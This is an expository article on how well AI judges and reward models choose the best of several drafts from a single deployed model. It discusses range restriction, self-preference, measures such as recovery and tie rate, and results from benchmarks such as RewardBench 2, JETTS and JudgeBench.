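# Testing AI judges on fresh samples from the deployed model

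## What a judge is used for, and two ways to test it

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the responses of other models. Developers use judges mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response and gives it a number, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the aim in both formats is to approximate human preferences. The judge's instructions can be very short. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation.

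Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant drafts four replies, a judge scores each draft, and the software sends the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-n selection. It draws n candidates for one prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Here the candidates are the four drafts, so n = 4.

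The policy is whatever produces the drafts. The term comes from reinforcement learning and is unrelated to the shop's refund policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use it for the language model that answers the query. Here it is more useful to apply the term to the complete response generator, meaning the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), its sampling settings and any tools. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compare systems in this wider sense. They treat Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt and the same model with a modified system prompt as two policies, but they treat the same model and standard prompt with a different random seed as only a clone of the first. So a shop that rewrites its assistant's instructions on refunds has a new policy, even though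 it still rents the same model.

To check the judge, the shop needs a reference label for each draft. It could ask an experienced support agent to rate the drafts, compare the refund amount in each draft with the order record, or pay for a stronger model's scores. Landesberg calls the reference an "oracle", which is scores that came with the dataset in one experiment, the correctness of mathematical answers in another, and a stronger model's ratings in a third. Despite the name, an oracle can be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5's scores as their oracle and a model about sixteen times cheaper as their judge, so their test measures how closely the cheaper model's scores match GPT-5's. If both models overrate long replies, the test will not reveal it.

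### Ranking models and choosing a reply

The shop may want the same judge for another job. Before it signs a contract, it runs two assistants, A and B, on 1,000 old customer questions and keeps the one with the higher average score. The quantity it needs here is the expected reference label of a response from each policy, which Landesberg and Narayan write as

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)],$$

where π is the policy and Y(π) the label that its response would receive. The shop estimates this by averaging the judge's scores over all m prompts, the most common method of aggregation according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*.

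Choosing one of four drafts calls for something else. Write S for the judge's score and O for the reference label of candidate i on prompt x. The software sends the candidate i* with the highest S, and what the customer gets is worth

$$O_{x,i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i S_{x,i}.$$

Only the order of the four drafts for this prompt matters. If the judge generally scores answers to refund questions too high, that makes no difference, because all four drafts answer the same question.

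A judge can work well for estimating a policy's average score but badly for choosing among drafts, because averaging reduces noise. Landesberg notes that the variance of a policy's average score shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts. If the judge's error on a single reply has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors are independent, the error of an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.3. When the judge chooses among four drafts, it scores each one only once, so the noise in each score directly affects the choice.

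But averaging doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. Landesberg and Narayan warn that judges often reward longer and more elaborate responses regardless of quality, which can make the worse of two systems score higher. Their benchmark included a deliberately unhelpful policy. Even after they calibrated the judge's scores against reference labels, the estimate for that policy was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, though the policy still came last because its true value was so low. A judge that is biased toward one system can still choose well among that system's responses. If a judge adds ten points to everything assistant B writes because of B's tone, and otherwise makes no mistakes, it may rank B above a better assistant A, but it will always pick the best of B's own drafts. Landesberg states as a theorem that a judge can give unbiased averages without making good choices,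 and the reverse.

Gao and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy in selecting the better output does not always match its usefulness for ranking whole systems, and that agreement with human rankings falls sharply when the systems are close in quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement for five judges, using human votes on 4,000 head-to-head comparisons. On single verdicts, the median agreement was a κ of 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the resulting ranking of nine systems, the median Kendall's τ was 0.667, which (leaving ties aside) means that 30 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human ranking. The two statistics use different scales and can't be compared directly, but the results show that verdicts that match human votes only weakly can still produce a ranking fairly close to the human one.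 That is not assured, since one of the five judges reached a τ of only 0.167. Research on search engines has long treated the two kinds of agreement separately. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), for example, distinguishes agreement on the relevance of individual documents from agreement on the ranking of systems.

Many published validations of judges nonetheless lead with a single correlation. Among 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examined, the correlation between judge and expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screened 54 judges, and 36 met its correlation threshold of 0.80. Because a high correlation did not seem enough, it then applied a stricter test of agreement, which 27 passed. A global correlation pools all prompts and all candidates. A within-prompt correlation is calculated after subtracting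 each prompt's average from both the judge's scores and the reference labels, so that only differences between candidates for the same prompt remain. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for the shop's choice of a reply.

### Where the candidates come from

A test of selection also needs sets of candidates, and here two distinctions are easy to run together.

One distinction is how many policies produced the candidates in a set. In a cross-policy set, the candidates for a prompt come from different policies, e.g. one reply each from four vendors' models. In a within-policy set, they are repeated draws from a single policy, like the support assistant's four drafts. The other distinction is when the candidates were made. A fresh draw is a response that the policy under test has newly generated, whereas a stored response comes from an existing collection.

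Both within-policy and cross-policy sets can be fresh or stale. Suppose the shop saved four drafts for each of 500 questions in March, then rewrote the assistant's instructions in June. The March drafts are within-policy because they all came from one policy, and stale because the shop no longer uses that policy to answer customers. If the shop sent today's questions to four different vendors, the resulting set would be fresh and cross-policy. Sets can also be mixed. Landesberg's main experiment used a cross-policy benchmark of stored responses to 5,000 prompts, in which two of the four candidates come from the same policy. A 24-prompt pilot in the same paper used fresh draws from one model.

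A deployment-matched test uses the same prompts, policy, number of candidates and selection rule as the intended use, so a cross-policy set is sometimes the right one. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), for example, describes a biomedical question-answering system in which a judge reads answers from several models and either selects the best or combines them. A matched test of that system requires a cross-policy set. The head-to-head votes in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also compare responses from different systems, so they differ in kind from the shop's choices, although both are single choices.

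The expensive part of such a test is usually getting reliable labels, not generating fresh candidates, as Landesberg and Narayan point out. The shop can have 2,000 new drafts by the afternoon but may then need weeks to get them rated.

### Measuring the choice

Landesberg proposes two end measures for best-of-n selection. Recovery is the judge's gain over a random choice, as a share of the gain that a perfect selector would make:

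$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{J - R}{B - R}$$

Here J is the average reference label of the candidates that the judge picks, R the average under random choice, and B the average when the best candidate is picked every time. Zero means no better than chance and 100% means as good as the reference labels allow. Top-1 accuracy is the probability that the judge picks the candidate with the best label, with ties broken at random:

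$$\text{Top-1 accuracy} = P\left(\arg\max_i S_{x,i} = \arg\max_i O_{x,i}\right)$$

The tie rate helps to explain poor results on the other two. It is the share of candidate pairs for one prompt that receive the same judge score, averaged over the N prompts:

$$\text{Tie rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \frac{\text{number of tied pairs for prompt } x}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal scores make 15 of the 28 pairs ties, a tie rate of 53.6%.

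In an example from Landesberg, four drafts have reference labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector sends the first. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, so the average label of the reply sent is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 = 0.7425. This is no better than random choice, so recovery is zero. The judge might still have a good global correlation if it scores these four drafts high and the drafts for some harder question low.

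Other judges, facing the same four drafts, would do as follows (the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand):

| Judge's scores | Expected value | Recovery | Top-1 accuracy | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tie | 0.7425 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.90 and 0.70 tie at the top, the rest differ | 0.80 | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.90 alone at the top, the other three tie | 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
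| 0.70 alone at the top, no ties | 0.70 | −27% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, half of the pairs tie, but the choice is still perfect because ties below the top don't affect it. The judge in the last row never ties and does worse than a coin toss, so a low tie rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good.

Recovery over many prompts is a ratio of averages, not an average of ratios, so prompts with large differences between candidates count for more, and a few easy ones can make recovery high. For example, a second prompt might have drafts worth 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the judge might find the best one. A random choice there is worth 0.30 on average, so the judge gains 0.60. If it scores all four drafts equally on the first prompt, recovery over both is 0.60 / 0.7575, or about 79%, even though the judge contributed nothing on the first.

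Recovery also doesn't show how much there was to gain. If the assistant writes four nearly identical replies, even 100% recovery is worth almost nothing to the customer, and the shop has paid for three extra drafts. It therefore makes sense to report the raw values alongside the ratio. Zhang and colleagues do something close to this in a test with fresh samples from one policy at a time. They compare the judge's pick with a single response, the average of all N responses and the best of them. The judge's pick beat the single response in all 32 settings, by 7.8 points on average with four candidates and by 17.2 with forty. However, their judges saw the same list of criteria for each question as the final grader, an advantage the shop's judge would probably lack.

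Landesberg breaks ties at random, while Zhang and colleagues keep the response generated first. The two rules should give the same result on average when the responses are independent draws from one policy, because the order of the draws doesn't affect their expected quality. In a cross-policy set that always lists the models in the same order, keeping the first response would break every tie in favor of the model listed earlier.

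The shop is in a common position. It has a judge with a respectable score on someone else's collection of responses from many models, and it wants to use that judge to choose among four new drafts from its own assistant. When does a judge's score on such a collection predict how well it will choose among drafts from one assistant?

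## What changes when every candidate comes from one model

A benchmark with responses from many models usually contains some very good answers and some very poor ones. Four drafts from the shop's own assistant tend to be closer in quality, so a judge with equally noisy scores will rank fewer of them correctly. The drafts also share a style and contain similar kinds of mistakes, and the assistant's sampling settings determine how much they differ. Some of these differences from the benchmark lower a judge's measured skill and others raise it, so a benchmark score can be too high or too low for the shop's drafts.

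### A narrower range of quality

Psychologists know the effect of a narrower range mainly from admissions tests, and call it range restriction. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, describe the standard case. A university admits the applicants with the best entrance scores, and can later compare those scores with grades only for the students it admitted. Among these students the correlation is lower than it would have been among all applicants. A formula by the psychologist Thorndike estimates the correlation for all applicants from the one for admitted students, and validity studies of American tests such as the SAT commonly apply corrections of this kind. Solved in the other direction, the formula predicts how far a correlation will fall when the range narrows:

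$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Here r is the correlation between judge scores and reference labels in the wider set, and r′ is the correlation to expect in the narrower one. The ratio u is the standard deviation of the reference labels in the narrower set divided by their standard deviation in the wider set.

This follows from splitting the judge's score into a part that tracks quality and a part that is noise. If the score's variance in the wider set is 1, quality accounts for r² of it and noise for 1 − r². If the spread of quality shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, quality's contribution shrinks to u²r², while the noise stays the same. The squared correlation is quality's share of the new total variance, and r′ is its square root.

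With r = 0.47 and half the spread, the contribution of quality falls from 0.22 to about 0.055 and the noise stays at 0.78, so the correlation drops to about 0.26. The judge's errors are the same size as before, but the differences between candidates are only half as large. A better judge loses less:

| Spread of quality, relative to the wider set (u) | r = 0.47 becomes | r = 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|
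| 1 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Pfaffel and colleagues note that the formula holds only if the relation between the two variables is linear and the noise is equally large at every level. A judge may violate both conditions. GPT-5, the main judge in Landesberg's paper, used only about 20 values on its scale from 0 to 100, so it often gave two slightly different replies the same score. For such a judge, the formula is probably too optimistic when the range is very narrow. r′ is best treated as the drop to expect if only the range changes.

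The choice of starting correlation also matters. The example uses 0.47, the global correlation in Landesberg's main benchmark, but most of the variance there was between prompts, and the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. A team forecasting choices among its own drafts would need to start from 0.27, which would fall to 0.14 if the spread were halved.

In admissions, the lower correlation is misleading because the university used its test on all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it. The shop, however, only chooses among drafts from its own assistant, so it needs the lower correlation, and correcting it upward would be a mistake. Range restriction also creates artificial variation between studies, as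 *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* points out for employment tests. The same judge can have quite different correlations on two benchmarks just because one includes weaker models.

The judge's practical value falls more than its correlation does. Landesberg shows that if quality and noise both follow normal distributions and no scores tie, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. The best of four draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. So if the labels of the shop's drafts have a standard deviation of 10 points and the within-prompt correlation is 0.47, the judge gains about 4.8 points over a random choice. If the standard deviation halves to 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.26 and even a perfect choice gains only half as much, so the judge's gain drops to about 1.3 points.

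Landesberg also tested the reverse case by widening the range. His benchmark includes a fifth response to each prompt, a deliberately bad one from Llama 3.3 70B. On the four ordinary responses, the judge had a global correlation of 0.47 and a recovery of 21.0%. With the bad response included, these rose to 0.82 and 67.2%. The share of pairs the judge ordered correctly, excluding ties, rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. All of this improvement came from pairs containing a bad response, which the judge ordered correctly 98.2% of the time, while its accuracy on pairs of ordinary responses stayed at 67.6%. Landesberg could raise the global correlation as high as 0.89 by adding more of the easy pairs.

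Recovery measures the choice itself, but it rose too because a bad candidate lowers the value of the random choice that the judge is compared with. In the earlier example of drafts worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the judge that scored all four equally had a recovery of zero. If we add a fifth draft worth 0.10 and this judge scores it lower than the rest, a random choice among the five is worth 0.614, while the judge's choice is still worth 0.7425. Recovery rises to 45%, although the judge is no better at telling apart the four drafts that the shop might want to send.

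*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes the same problem in research on search engines, where adding systems of varied quality can raise a judge's correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Landesberg's four ordinary candidates were already fairly similar, since three came from Llama 3.3 70B and the fourth from a larger model in the same family. A benchmark that mixes small and large models from many developers would probably overstate a judge's ability more than his did.

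### Lost cues about the source

A cross-policy set also contains cues that have little to do with the quality of a particular answer. If model A generally writes better replies than model B, and each has a recognizable style, a judge can always pick A's reply and be right more often than not.

*Style over Substance* (2026) examines a benchmark of written descriptions of emotion, in which each pair of descriptions comes from two different systems and carries a human preference. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could identify the source system with 99.5% accuracy, against 14.3% by chance. A probe that received only the lengths of the two descriptions and the identities of the systems scored 65.8. A fine-tuned text judge scored 66.5 and an audio-visual judge 66.8, so the judges that had access to the content scored at most one point higher than the probe. On pairs where the usually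 weaker system had written the better description, the trained judges still preferred the usual winner in 63–80% of cases. They scored between 20 and 42 on these pairs, while random guessing would have scored about 50.

When one assistant writes all four drafts, a judge can't pick the best by recognizing the system that usually wins. A judge that had relied on this shortcut would fall to chance, though it would improve on prompts where the shortcut had pointed to the wrong answer. These judges were trained on preference pairs with the same kind of cue, so they had ample opportunity to learn it. A general-purpose judge may depend on it less.

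*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models* is one of the few benchmarks to build both kinds of pair on purpose. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), to give it its full title, pairs a correct with an incorrect answer to the same question, either from two different models or from one model at different temperatures. The rationale is that in pairs from one model the judge must find a subtle flaw in the reasoning and can't lean on style. That is plausible, but not every stylistic cue disappears within one policy. Drafts from the same assistant still differ in length, for example, and a judge that likes long replies will go on liking them. (In Landesberg's benchmark, length did not systematically bias the judge's errors.)

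Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor responses written by the same model as itself, is a cue of this kind. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that merely behave similarly. In a cross-policy test, self-preference can raise or lower the judge's score. Suppose four vendors each supply one reply, and the judge always picks the one from its own family without reading any of them. Its top-1 accuracy is then the share of prompts on which that family's reply has the best label. A share of 40% puts the judge well above the 25% expected from guessing, and a share of 10% puts it well below.

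The same ambiguity makes self-preference hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, so it compares the judge's score for its own response with a separate "gold" judgment of that response. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a different baseline, because on hard questions a judge may vote for a wrong answer out of uncertainty. It measures how much more often a judge votes for its own inferior answer than for an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability.

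Recent results disagree about how much bias remains after such corrections. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge in a test on medical questions ranked its own answer more favorably than a panel of outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know the source. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of its true source. The two findings may be compatible. To remove the influence of writing style, Chae and colleagues had judges score selections instead of generated text. The medical answers were full text, so a judge could respond to familiar phrasing.

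Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the shop, because adding the same bonus to the score of every draft from its assistant doesn't change their order. It does matter when the bonus is uneven, e.g. because one draft sounds more like the judge than the others, or when it pushes several good drafts to the top of the scale so that they tie.

### Mistakes that are harder to spot

Candidates can differ in how visible their mistakes are, as well as in how good they are and how they sound. The evidence on visibility comes mostly from problems with a known correct answer. In these experiments, the judge reads one solution and returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

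*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and judges, with each judge assessing solutions from every model. Each generator produced 64 solutions to each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. The judges assessed eight of the 64, half of them correct where possible. Most judges reliably accepted correct solutions from any generator, but how often they rejected wrong solutions depended heavily on the generator. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

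A difference of this size can determine whether the judge is worth using. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 75% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17%, that falls to 53%, hardly better than the 50% you would get by accepting every solution.

Range restriction can't explain this result, because the labels are only right or wrong and the rejection rate counts only the wrong solutions. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues also used only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once. Their explanation is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model that overlooks a case early builds a consistent argument on top of the omission. A separate model that searched for surface errors did find fewer of them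 in the stronger generators' solutions.

The practical benefit was therefore greatest for weak to mid-strength generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. With strong generators, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o helped little, because both judges missed most of the errors. A benchmark that mostly uses models weaker than the shop's assistant is thus likely to overstate how many of the assistant's mistakes the judge will catch. A benchmark that mostly uses stronger models may understate that number.

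The relationship between judge and generator also matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared how models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without a judge. It estimates how much accuracy the shop would gain by drawing new drafts until the judge accepted one. To check the measure, they ran this procedure for 144 pairs of generator and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that verifier gain predicted the real improvement well.

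Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the judge's solutions were to those of the model it judged. As similarity increased, judges accepted more wrong solutions, and the gain from judging other families fell significantly.

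One reason they suggest is a bias toward familiar reasoning. The other is that newer models already check their work while they write, which leaves less for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A third possible reason is that strong models' mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. Two strong models are also likely to write similar solutions, so it is difficult to separate the effects of similarity and strength in these data.

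This seems to contradict the earlier point that a bonus for the judge's own family does no harm within one policy, partly because the formats differ. A bonus lifts some wrong solutions above a yes-or-no judge's threshold even if their order stays the same, but a judge that gives scores and sends the highest-scoring draft has no threshold. But if judge and assistant share a misconception, scores won't help, because the wrong draft will look as good as the right one. Testing a judge from another family, as Lu and colleagues recommend, is therefore still sensible, though their results can't show how much switching families would help a judge that gives scores. Both teams used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current ones.

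### How much there is to choose between

The difference in quality between the four drafts depends partly on settings that the shop controls. One is temperature, which determines how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Near zero, the assistant writes almost the same reply every time. At higher settings the replies differ more and some may get worse, so a wider spread can come with a lower average. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 by default, and Lu and colleagues used 0.7 throughout. Neither team tested how changing the temperature affects the spread of quality, so the shop would have to test this on its own assistant.

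The test should measure how much the reference labels vary, not how much the wording varies. Four drafts answering a customer's refund request can be worded differently and still all refuse it. The system prompt, like temperature, affects how much the drafts vary. A prompt that prescribes the greeting, the refund rule and the closing line leaves much less room for variation than one that only asks for a helpful answer.

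Near-duplicates reduce the number of real choices. If three of the four drafts are identical, the shop pays for four candidates but chooses between two. With normally distributed quality, the best of two is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four. A consistent judge will also tie three of the six pairs, so the tie rate will be at least 50% even if the judge makes no errors.

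A high tie rate can therefore mean either that the judge misses differences or that there are none, and reference labels help to distinguish the two. In Landesberg's main benchmark, the judge gave the same score to 66.5% of pairs, but only 16.1% of pairs had the same reference label. So most of the tied pairs did differ, although a few of the differences may have been too small for a user to notice. Landesberg then asked the same judge to compare pairs of responses directly, including 3,662 pairs that had tied on scores but not on reference labels. The judge stated a preference in 97.9% of these, and its accuracy was 78.5%, so it could often detect differences that its scores had not shown. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the difference in reference labels was small to 94.1% when it was large.

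The shop can tell which problem it has from the raw values behind recovery. If a perfect choice would score only one point higher than a random one on a 100-point scale, the shop should either generate more varied drafts or save its money and send the first one. If a perfect choice would score 15 points higher and the judge's choice scores only one point higher, the drafts are varied enough but the judge is choosing poorly among them.

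On some tasks, choosing among one model's drafts is also the easier job, because some drafts can be right and others wrong. If the assistant gets a question right half the time, four independent drafts will include both right and wrong answers 87.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would raise accuracy from 50% to about 94%. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, four drafts will include both only 18.5% of the time. In a set of mathematics problems with 32 candidates each, Landesberg found that 70% of the variance in correctness was between candidates for the same problem, compared with 19% of the variance in reference labels in his main benchmark.

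A judge's ability to exploit such differences depends on how easy the answers are to check. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but quick to verify, whereas checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Zhou and colleagues observed that judges often work out their own answer first and then compare. On hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

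Suppose two of the shop's drafts promise a refund of $40 and two promise $400, and the judge can see in the order record that the customer paid $40. The judge can rule out the two wrong drafts much more easily than it could choose among replies from four vendors that all name the right amount and differ only in tone. On questions like this, a judge with a mediocre score on a cross-policy benchmark of style and helpfulness may do better on the shop's own drafts than its score suggests.

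## Whether benchmark scores predict selection from one model's samples

The shop could use a published benchmark to predict which judge on a shortlist will choose best among its assistant's drafts, or to predict how much better the chosen drafts will be with a judge it already has. A benchmark can be good for picking a judge and still useless for forecasting the gain. If every judge loses half its skill on the shop's drafts, the ranking of judges stays the same but every forecast is too high.

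Most of the evidence concerns reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of better and worse responses to return a single number for any response. In best-of-n selection, a reward model does the same job as an AI judge, and several benchmarks test both.

### Reward models on mixed benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, with responses mostly from a pool of 20 models. On most prompts the reward model sees four responses, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. To measure selection, the researchers had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other test sets, which cover mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one of the 16. Across the reward models, the benchmark score correlated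 at 0.87 with the average result of the picks.

This is good evidence for choosing a reward model by its score on a mixed benchmark. But the 113 reward models vary widely in quality, which raises this correlation for the same reason that it raises a judge's. Malik and colleagues list both figures for 17 of them, and the correlation calculated from those figures is 0.92. It drops to 0.66 without the three weakest, which they deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also made the three best sets of selections. Lower down, the benchmark was less helpful. One reward model that scored 66.7 led to an average result of 50.0, while another that scored 60.0 led to 53.6. A shop with a shortlist is comparing decent judges, so 0.66 is more relevant to it, although 14 models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

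The choice of generator also favored a strong link. Malik and colleagues first tried better models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice between them to matter much. They settled on a weaker model whose responses varied more. That is reasonable for comparing reward models, but the 0.87 therefore comes from a generator that makes many mistakes. The same benchmark would probably be less predictive for an assistant that is usually right.

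The mathematics part of the benchmark predicted selection in mathematics and coding especially well. Benchmark scores predicted selection less well on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey precise instructions, and PopQA, which tests factual knowledge. Success on those two tasks also predicted success on the others relatively poorly, so the benchmark may not be the cause of the weaker results.

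*RM-Bench* (2024) describes a similar trend with another generator, Tulu 2 13B. Reward models with higher benchmark scores gave the generator larger gains in code and mathematics over greedy decoding, in which the generator always takes the most probable next word.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, reports much weaker rank correlations with best-of-n results: 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of two alternatives. But all its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which is what a comparison of only six reward models would produce. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones in one ranking can be enough to raise the correlation from 0.09 to 0.26, so these figures are weak evidence either way. On NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking, the new benchmark scored 0.92 and the alternatives 0.66 and 0.70, so it may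 still be useful for finding the best reward models.

### Judges that rerank one model's responses

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from *Variation in Verification*, tested AI judges on the selection task itself. Its benchmark, JETTS, contains responses from eight generators (6.7 to 72 billion parameters) to problems in mathematics, code and instruction following. For each prompt, a generator produced one response by greedy decoding and nine more at a temperature of 1, and the judge picked one of the ten. The reference labels came mostly from answer checks and code tests, though for one dataset GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses with its own.

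The team scored each judge by its normalized helpfulness:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here the p values are the average results of the judge's picks, the greedy responses, and the best available response for each prompt. A judge scores 0 if it does as well as always sending the greedy response, and 1 if it always picks the best one. Random choice scores −0.193, because the greedy response is usually better than a random sample. Recovery is therefore roughly (h + 0.193) / 1.193, which is approximate because h is an average over many datasets and generators.

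| Selector in JETTS | Helpfulness (h) | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| Always the greedy response | 0 | 16% |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 15% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 4% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

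All ten judges in JETTS beat random choice, but four did worse than the greedy response. A judge with positive recovery can therefore still leave customers with worse replies than they would get without it. If the shop currently sends a single greedy reply, the judge has to beat that reply.

The JETTS team also compared its results with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, where the two responses in a pair come from different generators. Judges that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the other, but small judges scored almost as well as large ones on RewardBench. Skywork-Critic 70B was only about four percentage points more accurate there than the 8B version, while its helpfulness in JETTS was more than four times as high. The team suspects that judges can get many RewardBench pairs right from formatting and other aspects of style. But the benchmarks also differ in subject,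 difficulty and number of candidates, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

A single JETTS score hides large differences between tasks. Almost every judge helped most with instruction following and somewhat less with mathematics, and most made results worse when choosing between pieces of code. In mathematics, a judge with about a tenth of the generator's parameters usually made things worse. No judge reliably beat a majority vote, which takes the final answer that most of the ten responses give. The judges had at most 70 billion parameters and date from around 2024, so current ones would probably score higher.

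### Benchmarks built from one model's responses

Some benchmarks take both answers in each pair from the same model. To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers from GPT-4o to difficult questions and discarded questions where the answers were all right or all wrong. From the rest, they made 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. They didn't mix models because weaker models' mistakes might be too obvious, and because judges might go by style or prefer their own answers. On these pairs, many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

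GPT-4o wrote both answers to every question, and it can't answer these questions reliably, so the benchmark may be unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. This makes comparing GPT-4o with other judges unfair in general, but the benchmark would suit a shop whose assistant runs on GPT-4o and which is deciding whether to use the same model as the judge.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is slightly older and includes both kinds of candidate set. Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses from 20 models (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). They also collected 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt, all from the same model. The four models that generated these responses were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

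With few exceptions, Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Leaving out prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong doesn't affect recovery, because the judge, a random choice and a perfect selector do equally well on them. But it raises the average gain per prompt. If a judge adds 20 points of accuracy on such a benchmark, and only a quarter of the shop's questions produce both right and wrong drafts, the shop should expect a gain nearer 5 points.

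Landesberg's mathematics slice comes from this collection. It has 512 problems with 32 candidates each, and because of the way that Frick and colleagues built PPE, every problem is a within-policy set. The slice is therefore a much larger test of selection from one model than the 24-prompt pilot, although its responses are stored and not fresh. Landesberg uses it mainly to check whether his findings hold when the labels are objective:

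| Measure | Main benchmark | Mathematics slice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 512 |
| Candidates for one prompt | mostly from different policies | from one model |
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Share of label variance within prompts | 19% | 70% |
| Recovery | 21% | 30% |

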